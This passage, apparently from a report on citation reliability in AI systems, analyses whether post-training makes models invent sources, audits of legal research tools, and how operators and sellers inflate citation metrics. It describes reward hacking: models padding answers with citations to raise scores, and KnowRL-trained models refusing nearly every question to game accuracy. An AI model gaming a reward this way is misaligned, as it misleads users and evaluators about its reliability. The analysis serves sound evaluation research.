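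Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts: a neutral one, one requesting at least two citations, one telling the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and one requesting a longer answer but not mentioning citations. This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations.

A program looked for each citation in five databases, and a language model with web search re-examined those the program couldn't confirm. The database check alone agreed with hand-checked labels on only 46% of a sample of 50. A real work cited with the wrong year counted as real, while a real title with another work's authors counted as fabricated. Naboulsi had also planned to count real works cited for claims they don't support, but the language model never used that label, so the results cover invented sources and not real ones that are merely on topic.

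An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated. For questions about obscure real works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final releases. Part of this rise occurred because the base models rarely cited anything, and an answer without citations can't contain a fake one. Across all the questions and prompts, 5% to 21% of the base models' answers had a citation, compared with 76% to 84% for the final releases.

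The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt.

| | Neutral prompt | Citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.04% | 0.77% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained models | 34.18% | 73.70% | +39.5 points |

Asking for citations made the post-trained models fabricate far more often and the base models less often. The two changes differ by 47.8 points.

A request for citations might also lead to longer answers, which have more room for fake sources. The fourth prompt tests this by asking only for length. Post-trained models fabricated sources in 73.8% of answers when asked for citations and in 45.5% when asked only for length, a gap of 28.4 points. The gap is 12.6 points in the registered analysis, which accepted every citation that the databases matched. Only 12 of 20 such matches checked by hand were correct, so Naboulsi had the language model re-examine 6,852 of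 them and reported both the registered and the corrected results.

Asking for citations also produced more of them per answer than asking for length did (1.48 compared with 0.97, averaged over all the checkpoints). This alone raises the measured rate, because an answer counts as fabricated if it contains at least one fake citation. If each citation independently has a 40% chance of being fake, an answer with one citation counts as fabricated 40% of the time and an answer with two, 64% of the time.

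Naboulsi later added three checkpoints. With all fifteen included, the rise for obscure works was smaller, now going from 8.1% to 44.8%, and the 47.8-point difference fell to 41.5 points. The drop among base models almost disappeared, because the base version of Qwen2.5-72B fabricated in 47.8% of answers under the neutral prompt and 71.7% when asked for citations. Naboulsi doesn't know why it behaved like a post-trained model.

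Across fifteen checkpoints, the odds ratio between base and post-trained models was 6.75, where 1 would mean that both respond to the request in the same way. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced it to 2.28. Much of the effect seems to come from post-trained models citing more, though Naboulsi cautions that the adjustment can't cleanly separate the number of citations from a greater tendency to fabricate them.

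### Would a simple reward favour the fakes?

Naboulsi also built a preference model that used four surface features: the number of citations, whether their format was correct, and whether the authors and venues looked plausible. It never checked whether a source existed. After training on outputs from the Tülu models, it preferred the final release of OLMo 2 to the base version in 86% of 3,600 pairs of answers.

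When both answers had the same number of citations, the preference fell to 51.6%. Naboulsi concludes that the preference model rewards quantity and that plausible-looking details add almost nothing, but there is very little evidence for the second conclusion. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, probably because neither answer cited anything. The preference model chose the final release in 38 of the other 48, so the other features may matter when there are citations to compare.

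The 86% figure shows that a crude reward could favour the versions that fabricate more, though it isn't evidence that the developers of Tülu or OLMo used such a reward.

### What the study can't establish

Fabrication rose for all three kinds of question, with no significant extra rise for obscure real works. This contradicted Naboulsi's main prediction, that the rise would be steepest for obscure works because a model is unlikely to remember the right answer and should be most likely to invent one. The twelve-checkpoint design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so that result alone was inconclusive. With fifteen checkpoints the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Naboulsi treats this as evidence against the prediction, but notes that the design still had too little power under the stricter threshold needed for several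 tests. A general rise is compatible with reward hacking, but it doesn't favour that explanation over others.

Instruction-following could explain the same results. A post-trained model has learned to do what users ask, so it may supply two citations on request even when it can't check them. The length-matched prompt rules out long answers as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out instruction-following. The timing of the rise also fits this explanation. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after preference optimization, with no further increase in the final releases. Most of the rise therefore came while the models were imitating examples, before they learned from preferences between answers. The people who chose those examples may have favoured well-cited ones, but that is a less direct kind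 of reward. Separating the explanations would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards.

Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to test the language-model judge, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have agreed. In a sample of 150 citations that deliberately included many fakes, the judge's "fabricated" label was right in 48 of 60 cases. The judge also became stricter during the study, labelling 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and 50% of the last 7,980, although the mix of material had hardly changed. These errors suggest that the published rates are too high, except perhaps for legal citations, which the judge had trouble checking. The comparisons between training stages are more reliable than the rates, because a test found no sign that the increased strictness affected some stages more than others.

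In a further experiment, a simple classifier trained on Tülu 3 8B's internal activations distinguished fake citations from real ones fairly well, scoring 0.886 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. Naboulsi doesn't conclude that the model knows which of its citations are fake.

Naboulsi answers the question in the study's title with "possibly, but not proven". Whatever the cause, a developer who rewards citations without checking that the sources exist will favour the models that invent more sources.

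### The citation reward in DR Tulu

A developer who does check has to decide how much each check is worth. DR Tulu is a small open model that searches for sources and writes long research reports. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, published the exact formula for its citation reward:

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}.$$

The second term, $R_{\text{fmt}}$, is the share of distinct cited sources whose identifiers match a passage the model retrieved. It is 0 if the answer has no citations. This term discourages invented sources, but an answer that cites only irrelevant retrieved passages still gets the full 0.4.

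The first term, $\overline{F_1}$, is the average of a score $f(c)$ over the answer's claims. For each claim $c$, a language model gives a recall score $r(c)$ of 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the cited passages support the claim fully, partly or not at all. It also gives a precision score $p(c)$ of 1 if the passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't. $f(c)$ is the harmonic mean of the two, or 0 if both are 0. An uncited claim scores 1 if the model classifies it as needing no citation and 0 otherwise.

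Precision in this formula therefore rewards relevance, which is much easier to achieve than support. But recall limits how much relevance alone can raise the score. A passage that is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim has $p(c) = 1$ and $r(c) = 0$, so $f(c) = 0$. With partial support, $f(c)$ is two thirds.

Recall has no such effect on the 0.4 for citations that resolve, because the formula adds that part separately. The table shows the reward applied to the bridge answer, assuming the judge makes no mistakes and every invented citation has its own identifier.

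| Citations | $\overline{F_1}$ | $R_{\text{fmt}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One real but irrelevant citation | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| The original three | 0.375 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Plus an invented source for each uncited claim | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Plus an on-topic page for each uncited claim | 0.375 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Plus a partly supporting page for each uncited claim | 0.79 | 1 | 0.875 |
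| All ten pages after every claim | 0.75 | 1 | 0.85 |

Inventing sources lowers the reward, and adding sources that are only on topic leaves it unchanged. But the first real citation adds 0.4 wherever the model puts it. Multiplying the two terms instead of adding them would remove this gain, because an answer with no supported claims would then score 0.

The formula also does little to discourage citation stuffing. The judge assesses all the passages cited for a claim together, so irrelevant passages cited alongside a supporting one are unlikely to lower precision, and each added passage may raise recall. Citing all ten pages after every claim scores 0.85, even though only 7.5% of those citations support their claims.

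A separate format reward gives 0.3 out of 1 to any answer with at least one citation in the right tags, and checks nothing else. It is meant to teach the model the output format.

Shao and colleagues had other protections against these weaknesses. They used the citation reward only for the first 650 steps of the main training run, and most of DR Tulu's improvement came from a separate reward based on rubrics. During training, a language model compared several answers to the same question and wrote new rubric criteria, including negative ones for tricks found in the answers. Shao and colleagues give the example of a model that copies retrieved text word for word to improve its citation precision. A new criterion can penalize the copying as soon as it appears.

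However, the system drops any of these new criteria if all the sampled answers score the same on it. A penalty for stuffing would therefore disappear if every answer cited ten pages per claim.

Shao and colleagues split a training run into two branches and continued one with the citation reward and the other without it. The two versions performed about equally well on their benchmarks, so the reward may have had little effect on the finished model.

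Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained a similar model with a reward that gives 50% of the weight to rubrics, 20% to citation quality, 20% to format and 10% to the use of search. They say they followed DR Tulu in combining these parts. If their citation reward uses the same formula, a single irrelevant citation that resolves would earn 0.08 out of 1.

In an earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-Grained Rewards* (2024), Huang, Wu and colleagues rewarded correctness, citation recall and citation precision separately. They gave the recall reward for each sentence and the precision reward for each citation, whereas DR Tulu's formula produces one number for the whole answer. A model can therefore lose reward for the nine useless pages and keep it for the one that supports the claim. However, the judge has to make many more decisions,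 and each mistake wrongly rewards or penalizes a particular citation.

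## How an operator can improve the figure

The operator, meaning the company that deploys a model, can raise a published score without changing the model. The operator decides which claims count, which judge checks them, which questions the test includes, which sources the system may cite and which stage of the measurement to publish. The table gives an example of each choice. Four use results from earlier sections, and the one about sources uses the invented answer about the Marlow Street bridge.

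| Choice | Change in the figure | What stays the same | Disclosure that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which claims count | Claude Haiku 4.5's fully supported claims are 10.9% of all its sentences but 24.9% of those a filter kept | The answers | The exclusion rule, and the number of sentences before and after |
| Which judge | One judge found support for 71.2% of Reddit Answers' claims, another for 89.0% | The claims and their sources | The judge's name, and its error rates on a labelled sample |
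| Which questions | Perplexity.ai had a citation recall of 58.1% on one set and 85.3% on another | The system | The questions, or a score for each type |
| Which sources | Admitting tourism websites and forum posts raises the bridge answer's recall from 3 of 8 claims to 6 of 8 | The number of true claims | The list of permitted sources |
| Which stage | Claude Opus 5 cited 98.0% of its claims but fully supported 37.1% | The answers | The count at every stage |

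An operator can combine these choices. For example, it can exclude the bridge answer's one uncited claim and then advertise 100% citation coverage. It can also lower a supplier's citation threshold or repeat a test until the system passes.

People with nothing to sell also change figures when they summarize them. The 2023 audit of four AI search engines found that about half of the sentences lacked full support, though some of those had partial support. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023), a news article from the university where the audit took place, reported in its summary line that 50% of "responses", rather than sentences, lacked supportive citations.

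### What the legal research vendors promised

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Between October 2023 and January 2024 they launched three AI tools that retrieve legal documents and write answers from them: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. Lawyers were wary of such tools because a New York lawyer had recently faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

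LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said in an interview that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Neither company published evidence for these claims, according to *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools.

Magesh and colleagues wrote or adapted most of their 202 questions and registered the set in March 2024, so they could not later pick the questions on which the tools did badly. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Another 70 concerned law that varied between courts or had recently changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing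 sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels.

People with legal training graded every answer by hand. A fourth evaluator, who had seen only the written instructions, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original final label on 85.4% of them (κ = 0.77).

The grading rule is stricter than the vendors' promises. Magesh and colleagues illustrate the rule with possible answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

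| Answer | Citation | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes | *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning | Hallucinated |
| Yes | None | Incomplete |
| No | Any or none | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | None | Incomplete |

An answer therefore counts as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or falsely claims that a source supports a true statement. The last column of the next table is calculated from the others and excludes the incomplete answers.

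| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate, 17%, but Ask Practical Law AI achieved it mostly by not giving usable answers, which happened on 62% of queries. Thomson Reuters had limited it to articles by its own lawyers, so it often had nothing to answer from. An operator could advertise the 17% and leave out the 62%. Both tools and Westlaw hallucinated less often than GPT-4 working from memory. But when Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI did give a direct answer, it was not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

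Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include a mistake.

### A real case that doesn't support the point

When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited *Luther v. Locke*. The case is real, but another judge wrote the opinion, which was unpublished and has almost never been cited. The citation is "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that it links to a real document. By that standard, a tool could link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, and still count as hallucination-free.

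Some errors are much harder to notice. Lexis+ AI stated that a Missouri law makes unauthorized camping on state land a crime, and cited *Byrd v. State*, a decision that describes the law but strikes it down. A lawyer who clicked the link and searched for "camping" would find text that appeared to confirm the answer. In another answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California decision as current law and cited the later decision that had overturned it.

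Lexis+ AI may not always have met even the narrow standard. Magesh and colleagues mention a 2024 report that it had cited cases from 2025.

### How the vendors replied

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. In a statement in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that Westlaw's tool, not Ask Practical Law AI, was the right one for researching cases and statutes. The Stanford team answered that the company had refused its requests for access to the Westlaw tool. According to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), the "nearly zero" remark had been about the Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study had quoted it against the wrong product.

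Thomson Reuters then granted access to the tool it had recommended, which gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI, but also nearly twice as many hallucinated ones.

LexisNexis replied that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. It also said that "linked" was an important word in its promise. A link means that the user can open the cited document, and a missing link means that LexisNexis could not validate the citation. This helps a lawyer check that a source exists, but most of the problems the Stanford team found were with what the sources were cited for.

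In June 2024, Mike Dahn, Thomson Reuters' head of Westlaw product management, responded to the Westlaw results by writing that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers had graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this with Stanford's figure of 42%.

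Both figures could be correct. Leaving out incomplete answers would raise the 42% to 56%. Counting a right answer with a wrong citation as accurate would raise it further, although Stanford's overall rates don't show by how much. Dahn's explanation was that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. That may account for part of the difference, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and don't present their rates as estimates for everyday use. But hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, and the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, which are probably among the least common in practice. Dahn's post doesn't include the questions, the definition of accuracy or the number of unanswered questions. With those, an outsider could work out how much each explanation contributes.

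Two months later, Dahn (2024) argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that "hallucination" was too narrow a word, because people often use it only for fabrications and customers may care at least as much about real cases that are wrong for the question. But he considered a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer a low risk, because a researcher who reads the case will notice. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, because they are harder to spot.

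The disagreement is largely about what lawyers do with a citation. Dahn is right that lawyers who read every cited case will catch most of these errors, but those who only check that the link works will catch almost none. Dahn wrote that users would need to check every answer even if the error rate were 1%. For him, the benefit is finding the right cases faster, so a high score would not be a reason to skip reading them.

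### Later tests and products

These results come from spring 2024 and are weak evidence about current products. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for this reason.

A later independent test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), did not include either company's tools. It compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Accuracy, which required an answer to have no incorrect elements, made up half of the overall score. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that all four products scored within four points of one another.

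Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after taking part, the published scores will tend to be better than the full set, even if every published score is correct. A list of everyone who entered would at least show readers how many results were missing.

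The vendors that stayed in could still choose which results to advertise. In its press release, Alexi compared its accuracy of 80% with the lawyers' 71%. It compared itself with ChatGPT on a different measure, on which Alexi was 8% more likely to cite valid primary law. The release's list of findings omits that ChatGPT was within four points of Alexi overall.

LexisNexis still makes promises about whether sources exist. LexisNexis (2025) described its citations as "real, verifiable, and linked to primary legal sources". In May 2026 it launched Shepard's Verify, which checks the citations in documents written by lawyers or AI and flags any it can't find. LexisNexis says the feature confirms that a cited authority "exists and is retrievable". LawNext inferred from this wording that the feature can't confirm that the authority supports the point (*LexisNexis Expands Lexis with Protégé Adding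 Agentic Skills Collaboration Workrooms*, 2026). Shepard's Verify should catch invented cases like those in the New York brief, but probably not *Byrd v. State*.

### Attaching citations to finished text

An operator can also raise citation coverage by adding a step after the model has written its answer.

1. The model writes an answer, from memory or from retrieved documents.
2. A program splits the answer into claims.
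3. A search tool looks for passages that resemble each claim.
4. A judge scores the best matches, and the program attaches a citation wherever the score is above a threshold.
5. The operator decides what happens to the remaining claims. It can leave them uncited, flag them, have the model rewrite them or delete them.

Google's grounding check takes a finished answer and attaches citations to its sentences. LexisNexis lets customers use general models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a separate program, the Shepard's Citation Agent, verifies and links whatever the system recognizes as a legal citation (LawNext, *LexisNexis Unveils the Next Generation of Its Protégé General AI*, 2025).

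Suppose a model writes eight claims about the Marlow Street bridge from memory, six of them true, and the second step finds a matching page for seven. Citation coverage rises from 0% to 87.5%. If all seven pages fully support their claims, citation recall rises by the same amount. The step doesn't change the claims, so still only six are true, and at least one of the seven cited claims must be false.

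The wording of a search also affects which sources it returns. A search for "Marlow Street bridge opened 1931" will probably return the misprinted survey and pages that copied it. A search for "When did the Marlow Street bridge open?" has a better chance of returning the correction, which gives 1934.

An operator can legitimately add sources after the model has written an answer, if the operator checks that each source supports the claim and doesn't imply that the answer came from those sources. Wikipedia editors do something similar when they find references for an unsourced paragraph. This step makes answers more reliable only if someone corrects, flags or deletes a claim when the search finds no support for it or contradicts it. An operator can show that this happens by publishing coverage before and after the step, and the number of claims the step changed or removed.

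Westlaw's KeyCite service puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on at least one point. Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool used a second step to remove citations to these cases. In the graded answers, the tool never cited a flagged case, but it sometimes stated a rule from one without a citation. In one answer, it correctly described a legal doctrine, then added an exception with no citation. The wording of the exception appeared only in a search result below the answer, from a Missouri case that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue.

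Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw may add citations after generating the text and suppress those with red flags. This is a guess, since Thomson Reuters has published few details of how the tool works. If they are right, suppressing these citations would improve the ones that remain but make the answer harder to check. Suppose an answer has ten citations, one of them to an overruled case. Suppressing that citation raises the share that point to good law from 90% to 100%. The answer still states the outdated rule, but the reader no longer sees the red flag that would have revealed the problem.

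### When outsiders write the sources

Operators don't control everything their systems cite. Sellers and publishers now rewrite their pages to appear more often in AI answers, a practice known as generative engine optimization. An answer that repeats a false claim from a seller's page can pass a citation check, because the page fully supports the claim.

*GroundedGEO* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models rank product pages higher when the pages contain unsupported claims. It uses 50 shopping queries, each with a packet of evidence made up of listing records, buyer reviews and certification registries. Each claim on a page gets one of five labels, depending on the best evidence in the packet.

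| Label | Evidence in the packet |
|---|---|
| Independently supported | A source independent of the seller, such as a buyer review or a registry, confirms the claim |
| Supported | A listing record documents it as fact, but no independent source does |
| Self-claimed only | The seller asserts it, and nothing else confirms it |
| Unsupported | Nothing in the packet confirms it |
| Unverifiable | The packet can't settle it |

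"Unsupported" doesn't mean false. A true claim gets this label if the packet lacks the record that would confirm it.

For each query, Xia and colleagues had a model rank five products from their descriptions, without showing it the packet. They changed only one product's description. The plain version gave core facts, and four richer versions of similar length and format each added three claims. The richer versions came in three forms, with claims about specifications, uses or a mixture. With three product orders, this gave 1,950 cases.

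The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, ranked the richer versions compared with the plain one. The score is the number of places a product gained divided by four, the most it could gain in a ranking of five products, so 0.25 means a gain of one place.

| What the richer version added | Specifications | Uses | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant claims that the packet supports | −0.012 | +0.010 | +0.020 |
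| Relevant claims with no support | **+0.092** | **+0.065** | **+0.065** |
| Details that don't matter for the query | −0.008 | +0.002 | +0.007 |
| Unsupported claims in a third party's voice | +0.042 | +0.023 | +0.018 |

Only the figures in bold are statistically significant. Unsupported claims raised the product's ranking by about a third of a place on average, while supported claims barely raised it. A seller who invents details can choose whatever best fits the query, but an honest seller is limited to the product's real features.

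Xia and colleagues also tested "evidence laundering", which presents unsupported claims as if an outside source had made them. The gain was smaller than when the same kind of claims were made in the seller's own voice, and it could have been due to chance.

The effect also depends on the model. MiMo-v2.5 did not rank pages with unsupported claims significantly above the plain version, and GLM-5.3-Flash showed no significant differences. A separate scorer, DeepSeek-Flash, seemed to favor plain pages, placing them in the top three 84% of the time, compared with 65% for pages with unsupported claims and 61% for those in a third party's voice. The experiment measured rankings, so it doesn't show how often a search engine would have cited these pages.

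Xia and colleagues then tried lowering each page's DeepSeek-Flash score in proportion to its share of unsupported claims. When they used the labels they had assigned while writing the pages, this penalty reduced the top-three rate of the unsupported version from 65% to 43% and left honest pages unaffected. When they added made-up confirmations to the packet without changing the page, the rate returned to 65%. They meant this to show that the penalty responds to evidence rather than wording, but it also means that a seller who could plant records in the packet could remove the penalty.

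The penalty can also hurt honest sellers. When Xia and colleagues removed the records behind true claims, the top-three rate of honest, detailed pages fell from 75% to 45%, close to the rate for unsupported pages. A small business with few independent reviews could be in this position. Automatic labelling was not good enough to solve the problem, because all three judges failed the accuracy standard the researchers had set in advance.

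An operator that allows sellers' pages as sources could publish separate support rates for independent sources and for sellers' own claims. A shopper could then see whether the support for "certified organic" came from a registry or from the company selling the product.

### Deliberate gaming and ordinary product choices

An operator can have a good reason for each of the five choices. A company might test its product on customers' questions because those are the ones it needs to answer well, or restrict its sources because it trusts its own editors. Links to cited cases would be useful to lawyers even if nobody published a score. Showing that an operator chose a measure to inflate its figure would require evidence such as internal messages or a definition that changed after a bad result.

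There is evidence that some sellers deceive deliberately. Xia and colleagues describe a $1.7 million settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission and Truly Organic, which had altered another company's organic certificate to pass it off as its own.

The evidence about the legal research companies is much weaker. LexisNexis already used the word "linked" in its 2023 marketing, so it did not narrow its promise in response to the Stanford study. Its product also marks citations that it can't validate. Thomson Reuters has warned users about inaccuracies on the Westlaw tool's home page since launch. It was selling the tool only to law firms when it refused the researchers' requests for access, so it may not have been trying to avoid scrutiny. Its executives did define "hallucination" inconsistently, but that could be carelessness as easily as strategy. One seemed to mean only invented cases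 and laws, while another meant any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false.

One vendor withheld its Vals results after taking part. This is the closest thing to evidence of deliberate selection, but the vendor may have had another reason, such as a dispute over the grading.

A buyer who takes "hallucination-free" to mean "correct" is misled, even if the company didn't intend it. Magesh and colleagues warn that such vague claims could expose companies to lawsuits for false advertising. An operator can make deliberate selection much less likely by registering the questions and grading rules before running the test, as Magesh and colleagues did.

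## Testing whether a higher score means more reliable claims

Suppose an operator trains a chatbot to cite more of its claims, and its citation coverage rises from 60% to 95%. The operator still doesn't know whether the share of true claims has risen too. That depends on the metric's construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on language model benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading if the test has low construct validity.

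*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives two signs that a test is valid. Its results are similar to those of other tests of the same ability, and they agree less closely with the results of tests of other abilities. Citation metrics can disagree even with one another. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), 12 of 14 models gave working links more than 94% of the time, but the models' scores for whether the linked page supported the claim ranged from 24% to 77%.

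Support is closer to the goal but differs from truth, even though *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) uses "factuality" to mean how well claims match their cited sources. A true claim can fail a support check. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes an AI agent that gave a roughly correct figure for the effectiveness of mRNA vaccines and named the right trial, but cited the identifier of an eye study that never mentions vaccines. Correcting the identifier would raise the agent's support score without changing its share of true claims.

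### A test of validity

An operator could test directly whether optimising for a metric makes claims more reliable.

1. Choose questions that resemble real use, keep them out of training, and have the chatbot answer them before and after the optimisation.
2. Draw claims at random from both sets of answers, including claims without citations.
3. Have people weight each claim by how much harm an error would do, without telling them which version made it.
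4. Have other people check whether each claim is true, using evidence they find themselves.
5. Compare the weighted share of true claims before and after.

If claim $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $t_i$ is 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise, the weighted share is

$$T = \frac{\sum_i w_i t_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose the evaluators draw ten claims about the Marlow Street bridge from each version. In each set, one claim gives the bridge's load limit and has a weight of 6, and the other nine have a weight of 1 each. The old version gets the load limit and seven of the minor claims right. The new version gets all nine minor claims right but the load limit wrong.

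| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citation coverage of all answers | 60% | 95% |
| True claims, unweighted | 80% | 90% |
| True claims, weighted | 87% | 60% |

Coverage and the plain share of true claims both rose, but someone deciding whether to drive a lorry across the bridge is worse off. The evaluators should also report how many true claims each answer contains, because a model can raise $T$ by leaving claims out.

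The fourth step matters because a model can cite a source that contains an error or shows only one side. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) partly automates this step for research reports. Its checker opens the cited page first, then searches for other evidence if necessary. But it checks only claims that could affect the judgment of a report, so its findings don't estimate the share of all claims that are true. The main test of the method also measured how often it agreed with people about which of two reports was better, which it did for 69 of 80 pairs.

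The samples have to be fairly large. If 85% of 200 claims are true before the optimisation and 90% of 200 afterwards, the margin of error on the five-point rise is about 6.5 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Detecting a real rise of that size four times out of five takes about 680 claims from each version, and more if many of them come from the same answers.

A rise also doesn't prove that rewarding coverage caused it if the operator changed other things at the same time. To separate the effects, the operator could train a second copy of the model the same way but without that reward.

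### Five training methods retested

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues ran a similar test, but checked whether search results supported the claims rather than whether the claims were true. They rebuilt five methods for making language models more factual and tested them first in each method's original setup, then on a common benchmark.

FactGRPO, the method by Chen and colleagues, rewards precision, detail and relevance. FLAME trains on pairs of answers ranked by their share of supported claims, and FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. KnowRL and FAITH reward correct short answers and give some credit for declining to answer.

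None of the five reproduced in full in its original setup.

| Method | Published result | Reproduced result |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 5.6 points better than standard training on biographies | 2.6 points better |
| FactAlign | Higher score than the original model | 2.7 points higher with the released model, 2.6 points lower when retrained |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted questions up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Up from 2.0% to 5.7% with the released model |
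| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies up 21.2 points | Up 1.1 points after about a tenth of the training |
| FAITH | Precision up 1.2 points without its search stage | Up 0.3 points |

KnowRL's gain reproduced, but the score rose for the wrong reason. Out of 500 questions, the original model declined 10.2% and answered nine correctly, while the KnowRL model declined 93.0% and answered two correctly. The metric excludes declined questions, so two right answers out of 35 attempts score higher than nine out of 449. The KnowRL model did make far fewer false claims, which has some value, but it also gave fewer right answers.

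The reward helps to explain this. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one costs 1 and a refusal earns 1. If $p$ is the probability of being right, an attempt earns on average

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1,$$

which is less than the 1 point for refusing unless $p$ is above two thirds. A model that rarely knows the answer should therefore refuse almost every time. In four of Amatya and colleagues' own training runs, it did, with refusals reaching 97% to 100%. A fifth run, with the settings and preliminary training that the original paper specified, kept refusals near 0.2%.

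The common benchmark used each of the five methods to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the resulting models' answers to the same prompts. It limited the length of the answers and reported how many claims each contained. It also calculated F1@K, which penalizes answers with fewer than K supported claims, and fixed K at 20 for biographies so that one model's long answers couldn't change another's score. A separate filter withheld credit for claims irrelevant to the prompt.

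These are the results for 490 biographies. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the original model.

| Version | Claims per answer | Precision | Precision after filter | F1@20 after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1%* | 23.7%* | 29.1%* |
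| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2%* |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2%* | 3.6%* |

FAITH has the best precision because its outputs contain almost no claims, and its F1@20 is close to zero. The only other significant improvement is FactGRPO's gain of 1.7 points in F1@20 after the filter. When Amatya and colleagues raised K from 20 to 23, that gain was no longer significant. FactGRPO also lost about 18 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA.

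A version trained without the relevance term could drift off the subject, as in Chen and colleagues' early experiment. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, this version wrote mostly about the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa and still scored 0.67 for factuality.

The study doesn't show that the published gains were false. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once on the common benchmark, used one small model, and updated only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. FactGRPO also had far less training than in its original paper.

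The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of training method. Rechecking the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that gave long answers. It also changed the ranking, moving FactGRPO significantly ahead of the original model. A true claim counts as unsupported if the search finds nothing to back it, so some real improvements may not have appeared in these scores.

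### Whether a justification helps readers find errors

A justification can also be useful without making a model more accurate, if it helps readers tell which answers are wrong. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) call this error verifiability in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. In their experiments, the justification is the explanation or reasoning a model shows with its answer, not a citation.

They first show a rater only the question and the answer, and ask whether the answer is right. A rater then judges the answer again with the justification. Let $G$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $c_0$ be 1 if the first verdict was correct, and $c_j$ be 1 if the second was. There are four combinations of $G$ and $c_0$, and Zhu and colleagues calculate the share of correct second verdicts in each:

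$$
\begin{aligned}
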